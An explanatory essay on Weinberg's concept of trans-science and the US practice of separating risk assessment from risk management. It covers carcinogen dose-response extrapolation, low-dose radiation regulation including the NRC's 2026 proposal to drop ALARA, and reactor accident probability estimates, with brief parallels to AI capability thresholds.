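# Trans-science and the separation of risk assessment from risk management, as a precedent for AI safety

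## Background: how regulators estimate risks they cannot measure

In 1972, the nuclear physicist Alvin Weinberg proposed the term "trans-scientific" in *Science and Trans-Science* for questions of fact that can be stated in the language of science but that science cannot answer. A typical example is how many cancers a trace of some chemical in drinking water will cause. An agency that has to decide about the chemical cannot wait for an answer that may never come. From the 1970s onwards, American agencies tried to separate risk assessment from risk management. Risk assessment means describing the harm an exposure may cause, how likely it is and how uncertain the estimate is. Risk management means weighing the options for dealing with the risk and choosing one, in the light of costs, law and politics. People who work on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) now draw similar lines between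 technical questions and questions of value, so the agencies' experience is relevant to their work.

The division rests on a simple picture of how science serves government, which Weinberg described in order to correct it. In this picture, a public issue has separate scientific and political parts, with scientists supplying the means and politicians choosing the ends. If the issue is whether to build a supersonic passenger aircraft, scientists report whether the aircraft will cause additional skin cancer, and politicians then decide whether to go ahead. Weinberg thought this was too simple even where science has clear answers, because a political goal has side effects that scientists must analyse, and a technical means has moral and political consequences that somebody must judge. His paper dealt mainly with a further difficulty, which is that scientists may not have a scientific answer to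 give.

Regulators of carcinogens (substances that cause cancer) needed to know how many extra cancers would result from the amounts of a substance that people encounter in food, air, water or at work, but scientists often could not measure this directly. Those amounts are usually small, and so is any effect they have. Cancer also appears years or decades after the exposure that caused it, by which time the same people have been exposed to many other substances. Deliberate experiments on people would be unethical. Epidemiologists can compare the health of groups with different past exposures, and a good study of this kind is the most convincing evidence available, but it comes too late for a new product because the people studied must already have been exposed. For most chemicals, nobody had done such a study. Regulators therefore relied on tests in which rats or mice received very large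 doses, and used the results to estimate the risk to people from far smaller doses.

### The regulatory setting of the 1970s

An older method had avoided most of this trouble. For ordinary poisons, toxicologists found the highest dose that had no visible effect in animals and divided it by a safety factor, such as 100, to get an acceptable intake for people. This method assumes that some dose does no harm. In the 1950s, during the debate over fallout from atomic weapons tests, evidence emerged that radiation might cause cancer at any dose, and evidence then accumulated that the same might be true of chemicals. Congress passed laws in the 1950s and early 1960s that required the Food and Drug Administration to ban food and colour additives shown to cause cancer. To impose such a ban, the agency has to find only that an additive can cause cancer and does not need to estimate how large the risk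 is.

Quantitative risk assessment developed because Congress told some agencies to balance the risks of carcinogens against their benefits, which required them to estimate how large the risks were. The National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), a congressionally requested study of how agencies assess risks, traces the shift to balancing partly to a growing belief in the 1960s and 1970s that society could not eliminate many risks entirely at a cost it would accept.

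The 1970s also brought many new federal laws on the environment and the workplace, better animal tests, and instruments that could detect chemicals at ever lower concentrations. The list of suspect chemicals grew much faster than knowledge about any one of them. According to the committee, scientists had definitely linked fewer than 30 agents to cancer in humans. They had reported some 1,500 substances as carcinogenic in animals, though that count included studies of questionable design. They had tested only about 7,000 of more than 5 million known substances for carcinogenicity, while more than 70,000 were in commercial use. Regulators had to work with this thin evidence under political pressure from both sides. Companies that would bear the cost of a restriction knew who they were and could estimate their losses, but hardly anyone could name the people it would save. Industry asked why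 concrete economic damage should give way to a health benefit that rested on a long series of assumptions. Groups of exposed people replied that the government need not wait for conclusive proof. In the case of the sweetener saccharin, Congress intervened with special legislation to keep the product on the market.

### From high doses to low ones

In the standard animal test of the period, one group of rats or mice received the highest dose it could tolerate, a second received half that dose, and a third received none. Laboratories used high doses because a dose that causes cancer in one animal in 10,000 will almost certainly produce no tumours in a group of 50. But some scientists objected that a very high dose may overwhelm the body's normal ways of breaking a chemical down, and so cause tumours that would never occur at the doses people are exposed to. Rats and people may also process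 the same chemical differently, which matters if the carcinogen is a breakdown product that rats make and people do not.

A dose-response curve relates the size of an exposure to the probability of harm. An animal test yields one or two points at high doses, but the regulator needs to know the risk at low doses, so an assessor has to assume a shape for the curve. Under the linear no-threshold model, added risk is proportional to dose down to zero, so no dose is free of risk. Under the threshold model, doses below some level cause no harm. Other curves bend, so that risk falls faster than dose.

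An invented example shows how much depends on the shape. Suppose that 50 rats receive 100 milligrams of a chemical per kilogram of body weight each day, and that 10 of them develop tumours while none of the untreated rats do. The added risk at that dose is 20 percent. People take in 0.01 milligrams per kilogram, which is one ten-thousandth as much. Suppose also, for simplicity, that rats and people run the same risk at the same dose per kilogram. Three curves that all pass through the observed result then give these figures:

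| Assumed shape of the curve | Tumours expected among 50 rats at half the top dose | Added risk at the human dose | Extra cancers in a million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, no threshold | 5 | 2 in 100,000 | 20 |
| Threshold at 1 milligram, linear above it | just under 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Risk proportional to the square of the dose | 2.5 | 2 in a billion | 0.002 |

Three or four tumours in the half-dose group would fit all three curves tolerably well. Yet the curves' predictions for people range from practically no cancers to 20 in a million. Testing rats at the human dose would not help, because even under the linear model, the expected number of tumours in a group of 50 would be 0.001.

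Larger experiments can detect smaller risks, but not risks as small as those regulators often worry about, which lie between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. The largest experiment on record in 1983, the ED01 study, used 24,000 animals, and its designers aimed only to find the dose that raises the incidence of tumours by 1 percent. The study also showed how hard it is to recognise a threshold. Its data on bladder cancer at first seemed to contain one, but when analysts replotted the data on a finer scale, tumours increased with dose even at the lowest doses. The National Research Council committee called the idea of a threshold "plausible, but not now confirmable". It added that people differ in susceptibility, so even if each person has a threshold, a single threshold would probably not apply to the whole population.

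The committee also gave a real example, from a 1981 National Academy of Sciences report on nitrites and related compounds. Scientists had used three mathematical models to estimate the dose of dimethylnitrosamine, a carcinogen, that would cause cancer in one rat in a million. The one-hit model gave 0.03 parts per billion, the multistage model 0.04 and the multihit model 2.7. The highest figure is 90 times the lowest, so an assessor who prefers the one-hit model will regard the chemical as far more dangerous at low doses than one who prefers the multihit model. (The committee's explanation of these numbers reverses the comparison, apparently by mistake.) These models only extrapolate from high doses to low ones in rats. Extrapolating from rats to people can change the calculated risk by a factor of up to 35, depending on whether the assessor matches doses by body weight, by surface area or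 in some other way, and the committee found no established scientific basis for choosing among the methods. Because the effects of the two choices multiply, together they could in principle change an estimate by a factor of about 3,000.

Biology can narrow the choice of curve somewhat. The committee thought that most experts would dismiss a curve on which risk per unit of dose rises as the dose falls, because it is very hard to think of a mechanism for it. Some scientists also argued that chemicals that damage genetic material directly are unlikely to have a threshold, while chemicals that cause cancer in other ways may have one, though the committee regarded this too as open to challenge. Several curves usually remain after such arguments. In the simple picture, scientists choose among them, but they have no data that would settle the choice.

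### False positives, false negatives and conservative assumptions

A false positive is a finding that a substance causes cancer when it does not, and a false negative is a finding that it is harmless when it does cause cancer. Small tests are prone to false negatives. Suppose a test on 50 animals finds no tumours. If the true tumour rate at that dose were 5.8 percent, the chance of seeing none in 50 animals would be 0.942 to the 50th power, or about 5 percent. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, the result therefore rules out only rates above about 6 percent. A substance that gave cancer to 2 percent of animals would pass the test more than a third of the time. A larger test lowers these figures, but never to zero. Weinberg complained that public debate had lost sight of the general point that no finite experiment can prove anything in the environment totally harmless.

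In risk assessment, an assumption is conservative if it makes a finding of danger more likely, so that errors favour protection. A conservative estimate of risk is therefore a high one. It is conservative to treat tumours in rats as evidence about people, to base the estimate on the most sensitive group of animals, and to use a linear no-threshold model rather than one with a threshold. Counting benign tumours along with malignant ones is usually conservative too, since some benign tumours probably turn malignant and others probably do not.

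An assessor cannot always know in advance which choice is the protective one, because that sometimes depends on the data. Adding tumour types together may produce a positive finding when treated animals have slightly more tumours of every type than untreated ones but no single difference is statistically significant. If only one type stands out and the rest show no pattern, adding them together may hide the effect.

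For a given body of evidence, conservative assumptions reduce false negatives but increase false positives. Toxicologists can estimate how often each error will occur under a given rule. But anyone who picks a rule also makes a value judgment, knowingly or not, about how many useful products society should give up to prevent one cancer. Agencies came to make many of these choices in advance by setting default assumptions, which assessors use unless the evidence in a particular case justifies something else.

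### Terms from AI safety

AI developers and researchers use their own terms for comparable work. A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do, and people use the results as evidence of the harm it could cause. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which an AI developer's own safety framework calls for stronger safeguards. The technical part of alignment is making an AI system follow given aims or values, and the normative part is deciding which ones it should follow.

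### Chronology

The dates from 1975 to 1997 come from a history by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) of its own risk assessment practice.

- 1972: Weinberg publishes his paper on trans-science in the journal *Minerva*.
- 1975: The EPA completes its first risk assessment document, on community exposure to vinyl chloride, an industrial chemical.
- 1976: The EPA issues interim guidelines for suspected carcinogens and recommends that analysts examine the health data independently of the economic impact.
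- 1980: The EPA publishes water quality criteria for 64 contaminants, the first time it applies its quantitative procedures to a large number of carcinogens.
- 1983: The National Research Council publishes its report on risk assessment in the federal government, which regulators come to call the Red Book.
- 1984: The EPA publishes its own framework, with an emphasis on making assessments transparent and on giving plausible alternatives within them.
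- 1986: The EPA issues guidelines for assessing cancer risk, along with others on mutations, chemical mixtures and harm to development.
- 1994: The National Research Council publishes *Science and Judgment in Risk Assessment*, whose committee divides over default assumptions.
- 1995: The EPA requires all its risk assessments to include a risk characterization, so that the process is transparent.
- 1996: The National Research Council publishes *Understanding Risk*, on how analysts should deliberate with the people who use their assessments.
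- 1997: A commission created by Congress publishes a two-volume report on risk assessment and risk management in federal regulation.
- 2023 to 2026: AI developers, Anthropic and OpenAI among them, publish and revise safety frameworks that contain capability thresholds.

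## Low-dose radiation: Weinberg's first example of a question science cannot answer

Weinberg's first example of a trans-scientific question was what small doses of radiation do to living things. Scientists know what would count as an answer but have no practical way to get one. The example mattered in 1972 because the Atomic Energy Commission, which then regulated nuclear power in the United States, permitted groups of people near a nuclear installation to receive an average of up to 170 millirems of radiation a year, a dose so small that nobody could measure its harm.

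### The mouse experiment

To show why, Weinberg considered how many mice an experiment would need. Experiments at high doses had shown that 30 roentgens of X-rays double the spontaneous mutation rate in mice. A roentgen, a unit of X-ray exposure, corresponds roughly to one rem, or 1,000 millirems. If the response is linear, 150 millirems, which is one two-hundredth of 30 rem, raises the mutation rate by half a percent. Weinberg reported that testing this prediction directly would take about 8 billion mice at the 95 percent confidence level and 195 million at the 60 percent level.

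He did not print the calculation. The reconstruction below is not his, but it comes close to both of his figures. Suppose that experimenters have N mice and expose half of them. Let μ be the average number of mutations they find per unexposed mouse, and δ the relative increase that radiation causes, here 0.005. The exposed half should then show Nμδ/2 more mutations than the other half. Counts of rare events vary by chance, and the variance of such a count is about equal to its expected value, so the difference between the two halves has a standard deviation of about √(Nμ). The experimenters can distinguish the effect from chance if the expected difference is at least z standard deviations, where z is 1.645 for one-sided 95 percent confidence and 0.253 for 60 percent. Setting Nμδ/2 equal to z√(Nμ) and solving for N gives

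N ≈ 4z²/(μδ²)

Weinberg gave no value for μ. If experimenters find one mutation in about 18,500 mice (μ = 0.000054), the formula gives 8 billion mice at 95 percent confidence and 190 million at 60 percent. The ratio between these two numbers is 42 whatever the value of μ. The ratio in Weinberg's figures is 41, so he probably used a similar calculation.

| Dose | Confidence | Assumed curve | Increase in mutations | Mice needed, by the formula | Weinberg's figure |
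|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 millirems | 95% | Linear | 0.5% | 8 billion | 8 billion |
| 150 millirems | 60% | Linear | 0.5% | 190 million | 195 million |
| 4.5 rem | 95% | Linear | 15% | 9 million | About 10 million, for 5 rem |
| 1.5 millirems | 95% | Linear | 0.005% | 80 trillion | None |
| 150 millirems | 95% | Quadratic | 0.0025% | 320 trillion | None |

The experiment needs so many mice because N is inversely proportional to the square of δ. Under the linear model, a dose 30 times larger produces an effect 30 times larger, so the experiment needs only one nine-hundredth as many mice. In a footnote, Weinberg considered testing a dose of 5 rem, roughly what a woman might accumulate over her child-bearing years at the permitted rate. That would take about 10 million mice. The experimenters would have to assume that a dose spread over years does the same harm as one given quickly, and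 they would still have to extrapolate from mice to people.

Lowering the confidence level to 60 percent helps less than it appears to, because experimenters would then find an effect two times in five even if radiation did nothing. An experiment of the size the formula gives would also miss a real effect half the time. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect at 95 percent confidence, experimenters would need about 18 billion mice.

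All of this assumes the linear model, which is itself in dispute. Weinberg noted that some experiments comparing X-rays with more densely ionising radiation suggested a quadratic curve, in which the effect is proportional to the square of the dose, but he called them suggestive rather than definitive because they too extrapolated from high doses. If the quadratic curve is right, 150 millirems has an effect 200 times smaller than the linear model predicts, and the experiment would need 40,000 times as many mice.

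### Three senses of "trans-scientific"

Answering the mouse question would take too much time and money, but Weinberg conceded that scientists with enough of both could answer it by ordinary scientific standards. He put the probability of a catastrophic reactor accident in the same class. He also applied the term "trans-science" more widely.

Weinberg thought that much of social science is trans-scientific because its subject matter is too variable. Hydrogen atoms are all the same, so physicists can predict precisely how a collection of them will behave. People differ from one another and are conscious, so social scientists can at best predict the average behaviour of large groups. But governments often need to know what one person will do. In the Cuban missile crisis, for example, President Kennedy had to guess how Nikita Khrushchev would act. Weinberg suspected that this limit would remain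 however far social science developed.

Weinberg also used the word "trans-scientific" for questions of value within science, such as whether pure research deserves more money than applied research. These do not fit his own definition, because they are not questions of fact, and he acknowledged that they concern what is valuable rather than what is true. Using one word for both kinds of question makes it less useful to a regulator, who cannot tell from it whether the data are too expensive to collect or whether no data could settle the matter.

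Weinberg found trans-scientific elements in engineering as well. Engineers cannot build a full-scale prototype of the Aswan Dam and wait a hundred years to see its weaknesses. Because of this uncertainty, they overdesign structures to withstand the worst conditions they can imagine. Overdesign costs money, which gives them a reason to collect more data. Regulators who rely on conservative assumptions are in a similar position, but someone else usually pays for the extra safety margin.

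In a letter to *Minerva* about Weinberg's paper, a reader raised a related objection. The reader found the distinction between science and trans-science useful, but complained that Weinberg's examples mix questions that scientific institutions inherently cannot answer with questions they cannot answer yet because knowledge is limited. The reader wanted to separate the two.

The objection succeeds against the mouse example. The formula contains μ, the number of mutations experimenters find per mouse, which depends on their instruments. If a method such as genome sequencing revealed ten new mutations in every mouse, and radiation raised the rate of all of them in the same proportion, the experiment would need about 43,000 mice, less than twice the size of the ED01 study of the 1970s. The figure of 8 billion therefore reflects the methods of Weinberg's time as well as the small dose. But no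 instrument will ever show whether pure research deserves more money than applied research.

The distinction matters less to an official who has to decide by a certain date. Weinberg's working test was whether scientists could answer a question from what they already know, or from research that is reasonably quick and not disproportionately expensive. A question can fail that test for either of the letter writer's reasons. But if the ignorance is temporary, it makes sense to pay for research and set a date for reviewing the decision, whereas more research on a pure question of value would waste money.

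### Weinberg's remedies

Weinberg thought that a scientist's most important duty in these disputes was to make clear where science ends and trans-science begins. He thought scientists had failed to do this in the dispute over low-level radiation, in which the scientists John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, who considered the permitted doses too dangerous, opposed most nuclear scientists. According to Weinberg, neither side was quite willing to say that the question was unresolvable. He thought the argument would have been far more sensible, and could have begun on moral or aesthetic grounds, if they had admitted this at the outset. He acknowledged that this takes a selfless honesty that is hard for a scientist with a position to maintain.

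Weinberg was a nuclear physicist writing about a dispute over nuclear power, and his advice would have settled less than he implied. Suppose both sides had agreed that nobody could know the effect of 170 millirems a year. The government would keep the limit where it was if critics had to prove harm, and lower it if the industry had to prove safety. Admitting ignorance shows that somebody has to decide who bears the burden of proof, but it does not help them decide.

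Weinberg favoured adversary procedures for the part of a dispute that science cannot settle. He meant formal hearings where opposing experts and laymen argue before someone with the power to decide. His model was the hearing held before a nuclear reactor was built. A licensing board had to find "reasonable assurance" of public health and safety, opponents could intervene, and each side could cross-examine the other. Weinberg thought this was a poor way to establish scientific truth, because lawyers cannot reliably tell which scientist is more competent. But when the dispute is about opinion, a witness's credibility matters at least as much as competence, and cross-examination can force a scientist to admit how little is known.

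Weinberg wanted scientists to settle everything they could before a hearing began, and he returned to the supersonic aircraft as an example. Experts agreed that more sunlight causes more skin cancer, so he left that question to the normal procedures of science. They had less direct evidence about how much the exhaust would affect stratospheric ozone, and he thought a hearing might help with that question. Whether to build the aircraft remained a decision for politicians, because people disagreed about the values involved.

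Weinberg also discussed a weakness of hearings. The law professor Harold Green argued that representatives of the public usually know less than the applicant's experts, and that the Atomic Energy Commission's staff sided with the applicant. Weinberg replied that many applicants found the staff's reviews painfully slow, which answers the charge of bias better than the charge of unequal knowledge. Applicants' complaints about delay have since influenced the government. National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) describes a final rule of November 2026 by which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), today's regulator of civilian nuclear power, set strict deadlines for contested licensing hearings. The most complex cases will usually follow an 18-month schedule, and boards must begin hearing evidence as soon as practicable.

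Weinberg also defended open public debate, though he listed its drawbacks. Laymen may confuse questions that experts have settled, and political pressure may force a decision before the facts are in. He also feared that a public used to debating pesticides and reactors might claim the right to judge questions that belong to science alone. But he concluded that in a democracy, the public has as much right to join the debate as it demands. Its involvement also pushes experts to separate what they know from what they believe. He expected scientists to keep to scientific standards even when they argued on opposite political sides. He cited the journalist Robert Bartley, who had asked what scientists without detachment have to offer that other people do not.

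Weinberg's remaining remedy was to improve the technology until the disputed risk becomes small. By 1972, engineers could build reactors that emitted a hundredth or less of what the original standards allowed, and the government was lowering the standards accordingly. Weinberg claimed that this moved the question from trans-science towards science, because emissions were now much closer to zero, where all scientists agree that there is no danger. His own arithmetic suggests otherwise, since at a hundredth of the dose the mouse experiment would need 10,000 times as many mice, making the remaining effect harder to measure. Lower emissions do reduce the stakes, because the most harm that anyone can plausibly attribute to the remaining dose is far smaller. Weinberg also mentioned more speculative remedies of the same kind, such as immunising people against cancer.

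For about 50 years, American regulators have required nuclear plants, hospitals and other users of radioactive material to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable", even when the doses are already below the legal limit. This principle, known as ALARA, allows a regulator to act without knowing the shape of the dose-response curve, as long as some reduction is cheap enough to be worth making.

### Evidence from nuclear workers

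Researchers have since studied low doses in people by following large numbers of nuclear workers whose employers recorded their doses. They usually report an excess relative risk, which is the proportional increase in the cancer rate per unit of dose. The unit is the sievert (100 rem) or the gray, which is about equal to a sievert for the gamma rays and X-rays to which most of these workers were exposed. An excess relative risk of 0.5 per sievert means that a worker with a total dose of one sievert has a cancer rate 50 percent higher than that of an otherwise similar worker with no dose.

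The largest of these studies pooled workers from 15 countries. *Radiation-related occupational cancer and its recognition criteria in South Korea*, a review, reports that the study's estimate was no longer statistically significant without the Canadian workers, whose recorded doses were uncertain. *How Does Environmental and Occupational Exposure Contribute to Carcinogenesis*, also a review, gives the solid-tumour result from INWORKS, a later study of workers in France, Britain and the United States. In *Cancer mortality and incidence following external occupational radiation exposure*, Haylock, Gillies and colleagues (2018) analysed a British national registry whose members they had followed for an average of 32 years.

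| Study | Workers | Deaths counted | Excess relative risk per sievert or gray | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15-country study | 407,391 | All cancers | 0.97 | 0.27 to 1.8 (95%) |
| INWORKS, earlier analysis | 308,297 | Solid cancers | 0.47 | 0.18 to 0.79 (90%) |
| British registry | 167,003 | All cancers except leukaemia | 0.28 | 0.06 to 0.53 (90%) |

All three intervals exclude zero and overlap one another, but the studies are not independent, because INWORKS also includes British workers. Haylock and colleagues found the same value, 0.28, when they counted new cancer cases instead of deaths. Long-term, low exposure at work therefore does seem to cause some cancers, and the evidence for this is much better than what Weinberg had. But a positive slope across all the workers does not show that the line continues straight down to zero dose.

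Repeating Weinberg's calculation for people shows why. The American dose limit for a member of the public is 100 millirems a year, or a thousandth of a sievert. If the British estimate applies in proportion at that level, a single year at the limit raises a person's risk of dying from cancer by 0.028 percent of its normal value. About 20 percent of Americans die of solid cancers anyway, so among a million people the radiation would add about 56 deaths to 200,000. To detect this at 95 percent confidence, researchers would have to follow roughly 550 million people, half of them exposed, until they all died. The two halves would also have to match almost perfectly in smoking, diet and everything else that affects cancer. David Brenner, a radiation researcher at Columbia University, described the difficulty in Texas Public Radio's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation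 safety rule* (2026) as looking for a very small increase over a very large background.

The range of doses in dispute has narrowed. Cancer risk among atomic bomb survivors is proportional to dose down to about 100 milligrays, or roughly 10 rem. *Updated Mortality Analysis of SELTINE, the French Cohort of Nuclear Workers, 1968–2014* describes effects above that level as well established and the shape of the dose-response curve below it as an open question. A 2020 analysis cited by the NRC concluded that if a threshold for cancer exists, it is no higher than 1 rem, which is ten times the annual limit for the public and a fifth of the annual limit for workers.

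Critics of the linear model draw a different conclusion. Reason's *Needlessly Strict Federal Rules on Radiation Exposure Are Stalling Nuclear Power Development* (2025) reports that researchers at Idaho National Laboratory reviewed the literature and found that studies have generally not shown significant harm from doses below 10 rem received slowly. The researchers also pointed to the ways cells repair damage, and recommended a limit of 500 millirems a year for the public, five times the present limit. The Health Physics Society, a professional body, likewise holds that effects below about 10 rem are not statistically different from zero.

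Cell repair is a real reason to doubt that risk stays proportional to dose, since a body that repairs damage well at low dose rates might suffer less than the linear model predicts. The lack of statistically significant results is a weaker reason, because most studies of small doses are too small to find a significant effect even if the linear model is exactly right. Jack Devanney, a campaigner against the model, challenges it more directly in *Annual radiation limits are biological nonsense and murderously inefficient*. He quotes recent analyses of the bomb survivors that found statistically significant upward curvature, which means that risk falls faster than dose, much as the experiments in Weinberg's footnote had suggested. Such a curve lowers the estimated risk at small doses without implying a threshold. The survivors also received their whole dose almost at once, so these analyses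 do not settle what happens to workers exposed over decades.

### The 2025 executive order and the regulator's response

When the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) last thoroughly revised its radiation standards, in 1991, it stated that scientists had not firmly established whether very low doses of radiation cause cancer or, if they do, whether the effect is proportional to dose. It chose the linear no-threshold model "as a policy matter", because there was no convincing evidence of a threshold. Weinberg had asked for this kind of candour. The NRC also had to decide how much risk was acceptable, and it set the limit for workers so that their risk of dying from radiation-induced cancer would roughly equal the risk of death in other industries.

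A first challenge to the model came in 2015, when the NRC received three petitions to abandon it, based largely on the theory that small doses of radiation are good for people. The petitioners wanted to double the annual limit for workers to 10 rem and raise the limit for the public to the same level, a hundredfold increase. The NRC rejected the petitions in 2021, noting that no authoritative scientific advisory body supported the theory as a basis for regulation.

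On 23 May 2025, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to reconsider both the linear model and ALARA. The order also required the NRC to consider "determinate radiation limits", meaning fixed doses below which no further precautions would be necessary. According to the American Institute of Physics, the order criticised the linear model as lacking a "sound scientific basis". The same order, whose stated purpose was to build more reactors, set a policy of expanding American nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts in 2024 to 400 by 2050.

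In July 2026, the NRC published its response as a proposed rule, which kept the linear model. The NRC acknowledged that cell repair and other biological responses complicate the model at low doses, but found that no alternative had enough scientific support to replace it. It also rejected fixed limits for cancer, because they would need a threshold and scientists have not agreed that one exists. The NRC already uses such limits for effects with known thresholds, such as skin damage.

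However, the proposal would remove ALARA. The NRC would instead specify protective measures that become stricter as doses approach the legal limits. Those limits would stay at 5 rem a year for workers and 100 millirems for the public, but with new exceptions. Some workers could exceed the annual limit if their doses over several years stayed within bounds, and companies could apply for higher public limits case by case. The NRC argues that ALARA had lost its emphasis on what is reasonable, and that inspectors and companies had come to treat any possible dose reduction as compulsory, at great cost and with little benefit to health.

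Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, compared ALARA to telling drivers who already have a 55-mile-an-hour limit that they must also drive as slowly as reasonably achievable. He told reporters that designers of small reactors could move faster if they knew what the regulator would accept. According to Texas Public Radio, Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, replied that without ALARA, companies would lose the incentive to maintain practices that protect workers and the public. In WTOP News' *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule* (2026), an industry representative answered that companies would keep reducing doses, and the NRC pointed out that work in high-radiation areas is slow and expensive anyway.

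Nieh's comparison has some force, because "reasonable" is vague and people interpret it differently, but it leaves out what the linear model implies. If risk continues below the limit, a dose of 4 rem is more dangerous than 1 rem, and a cheap measure that prevents the difference is worth taking. The NRC accepts that model for setting limits but would no longer require companies to look for every such measure. One can defend this change on grounds of cost, but the NRC's draft analysis estimates measurable savings to industry of only about $9.5 million a year, which is modest given the claim that ALARA holds back nuclear power. The analysis also lists benefits that the agency could not quantify.

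The NRC describes the change as a way to reduce subjectivity, and it would leave companies and inspectors with less to argue about. But somebody still has to judge how much effort a small and uncertain reduction in risk is worth. Under the proposal, the NRC would make that judgment once, when it writes the rule, rather than plant by plant. The science partly constrained the outcome. In his order, the President invited the agency to drop the linear model, and the agency declined because it had no better one. It then proposed changing the policy based on the model, which required no new evidence about cancer.

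The public could comment on the proposal until 31 August 2026. The executive order had set a deadline of 23 November 2026 for final rules, but Power Magazine reported that Nieh conceded some would come later. The radiation rule appears to have been one of these, since it was apparently still pending in late November. Texas Public Radio had reported that it could take effect early in 2027. The Energy Department, which runs its own nuclear sites, had already stopped using ALARA.

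## Reactor accidents: estimating the probability of events that have hardly ever happened

Weinberg's second example of a trans-scientific question was the probability of a very unlikely disaster, such as a catastrophic reactor accident or an earthquake that destroys the Hoover Dam. Engineers calculate such probabilities, and in 1972 Weinberg quoted a figure of about one in ten million per reactor per year. He distrusted it because it was too small for anyone to check by observation, and because nobody could prove that the engineers had thought of every way a reactor might fail. Reactors have since run long enough to test part of the method.

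### How an accident tree produces a number

Engineers cannot observe how often reactors suffer catastrophes, but they know roughly how often valves stick and pumps fail to start, because they have used and tested large numbers of them. Accident trees combine these failure rates. An event tree starts from a first failure, such as a burst pipe, and branches forward according to whether each safety system works. A fault tree starts from an unwanted event, such as the loss of emergency cooling, and works backward to the failures that could cause it. If several things must all go wrong, the engineer multiplies their probabilities. If any one of several paths leads to the accident, the engineer adds the probabilities of the paths. Engineers call the whole procedure, including an estimate of the consequences, probabilistic risk assessment.

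Suppose a cooling pipe bursts once in 1,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). Either of two emergency pumps can then cool the core, and each fails to start once in 100 attempts. If the pumps fail independently, both fail once in 10,000 attempts. The probability of a meltdown is therefore 1/1,000 × 1/10,000, or one in ten million per reactor-year.

Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the failures are independent. If one pump failure in ten comes from a maintenance mistake that disables both pumps, they fail together about once in 1,000 attempts, and the true probability is about ten times the calculated one. Engineers call this a common cause failure. The burst pipe and the pump failures may also share a cause, since an earthquake could break both the pipe and the pumps. Omitting a path can cause an even larger error. If the engineers overlook one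 with a probability of one in 100,000, the true total is about 100 times the calculated one, and nothing in the calculation reveals the omission.

### What years without an accident can show

Weinberg wrote that checking his figure directly would mean building 1,000 reactors and running them for 10,000 years. Over those ten million reactor-years, a rate of one accident per ten million would produce one accident on average. Even this experiment would not settle whether the figure was right, because if it were exactly right, there would still be a 37 percent chance of no accident and a 26 percent chance of two or more.

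A clean record only sets an upper limit on the accident rate, as with the 50 animals that develop no tumours. If accidents happen independently at a constant rate λ, the probability of none in N reactor-years is e^(−λN), which falls to 5 percent when λN is about 3, so the upper limit at 95 percent confidence is about 3/N. By 1975, commercial reactors of the main American types had run for some 200 reactor-years without melting any fuel. On that evidence alone, the rate could have been as high as one accident in 67 reactor-years. Ruling out rates above one in ten million reactor-years would take 30 million reactor-years without an accident.

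### Whether all the safety rods can fail

Weinberg used a boiling water reactor to illustrate what he saw as the limits of science. Operators shut such a reactor down by inserting rods that halt the chain reaction. If every rod failed just as the turbine tripped, the result would be a catastrophe unless further countermeasures worked. Weinberg thought scientists could establish this beyond dispute, but that they could not answer whether all the rods can ever fail at once. Experts agreed that the probability was extremely small, but some called the event incredible and others did not.

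A designer who considers an accident incredible has no reason to protect against it. Soviet engineers for a time built pressurised water reactors without containment shells, partly because they believed their cooling systems were too rugged for the accidents that a shell is meant to contain. They later changed their minds. According to Weinberg, public discussion in the United States made unlikely accidents seem more plausible than the engineers had intended, and reactors acquired one safety system after another. He still considered the American emphasis on safety an advantage.

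### The Reactor Safety Study and the Lewis review

The first full probabilistic risk assessment of nuclear power began in the year Weinberg's paper appeared. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed about 60 people for three years at a cost of about $4 million. Their report was the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400. They put the probability of a core melt at one in 20,000 per reactor-year, uncertain by a factor of 5 either way, and expected most core melts to kill nobody. They put the probability of an accident with 100 or more early deaths at one in ten million, the same as Weinberg's figure. They admitted that they could not prove they had covered every accident sequence, but thought it unlikely that they had missed one that would significantly change the result.

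Rasmussen's team also declined to judge whether the risk was acceptable, which they left to "a broader segment of society". This formally separated risk assessment from risk management. But they wrote in their executive summary that 100 reactors were about as likely to kill 1,000 people as a meteorite was, and a reader could easily take that comparison as a verdict on acceptability.

In 1977, the NRC appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis that included both critics and defenders of the study. Its *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) found that people had misused the study to judge whether reactor risks were acceptable. The group approved of the method but could not tell whether the calculated probabilities were too high or too low. It offered no error bounds of its own, but was sure that the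 study's, a factor of 5, were "greatly understated". Lewis said in *Nuclear Reactors*, an episode of the television program The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, that he thought Rasmussen agreed.

Their reasons included thin data, poor statistics and weak treatment of common cause failures. Rasmussen's team had also studied only two reactors in detail and applied the results to about 100. One of the two had an automatic pump trip that made a particular kind of core melt 10 times less likely, but many of the other reactors lacked one. Other errors made the estimate too high, such as giving no credit for operators' ability to improvise, as they had done during a fire at the Browns Ferry plant.

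The worst calculation concerned Weinberg's question about the rods. Rasmussen's team wanted the probability that three adjacent control rods would fail together, and they knew that a single rod fails about once in 10,000 times. If rods fail independently, the probability is one in a trillion. If one rod failure in 100 involves all three, it is one in a million. The team multiplied these two probabilities and took the square root, which gave one in a billion. An ordinary average would have given about one in two million, 500 times higher, and the team had no good reason to prefer either method. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of the procedure "boggles the mind". They thought it better to state upper and lower bounds than to invent a single number.

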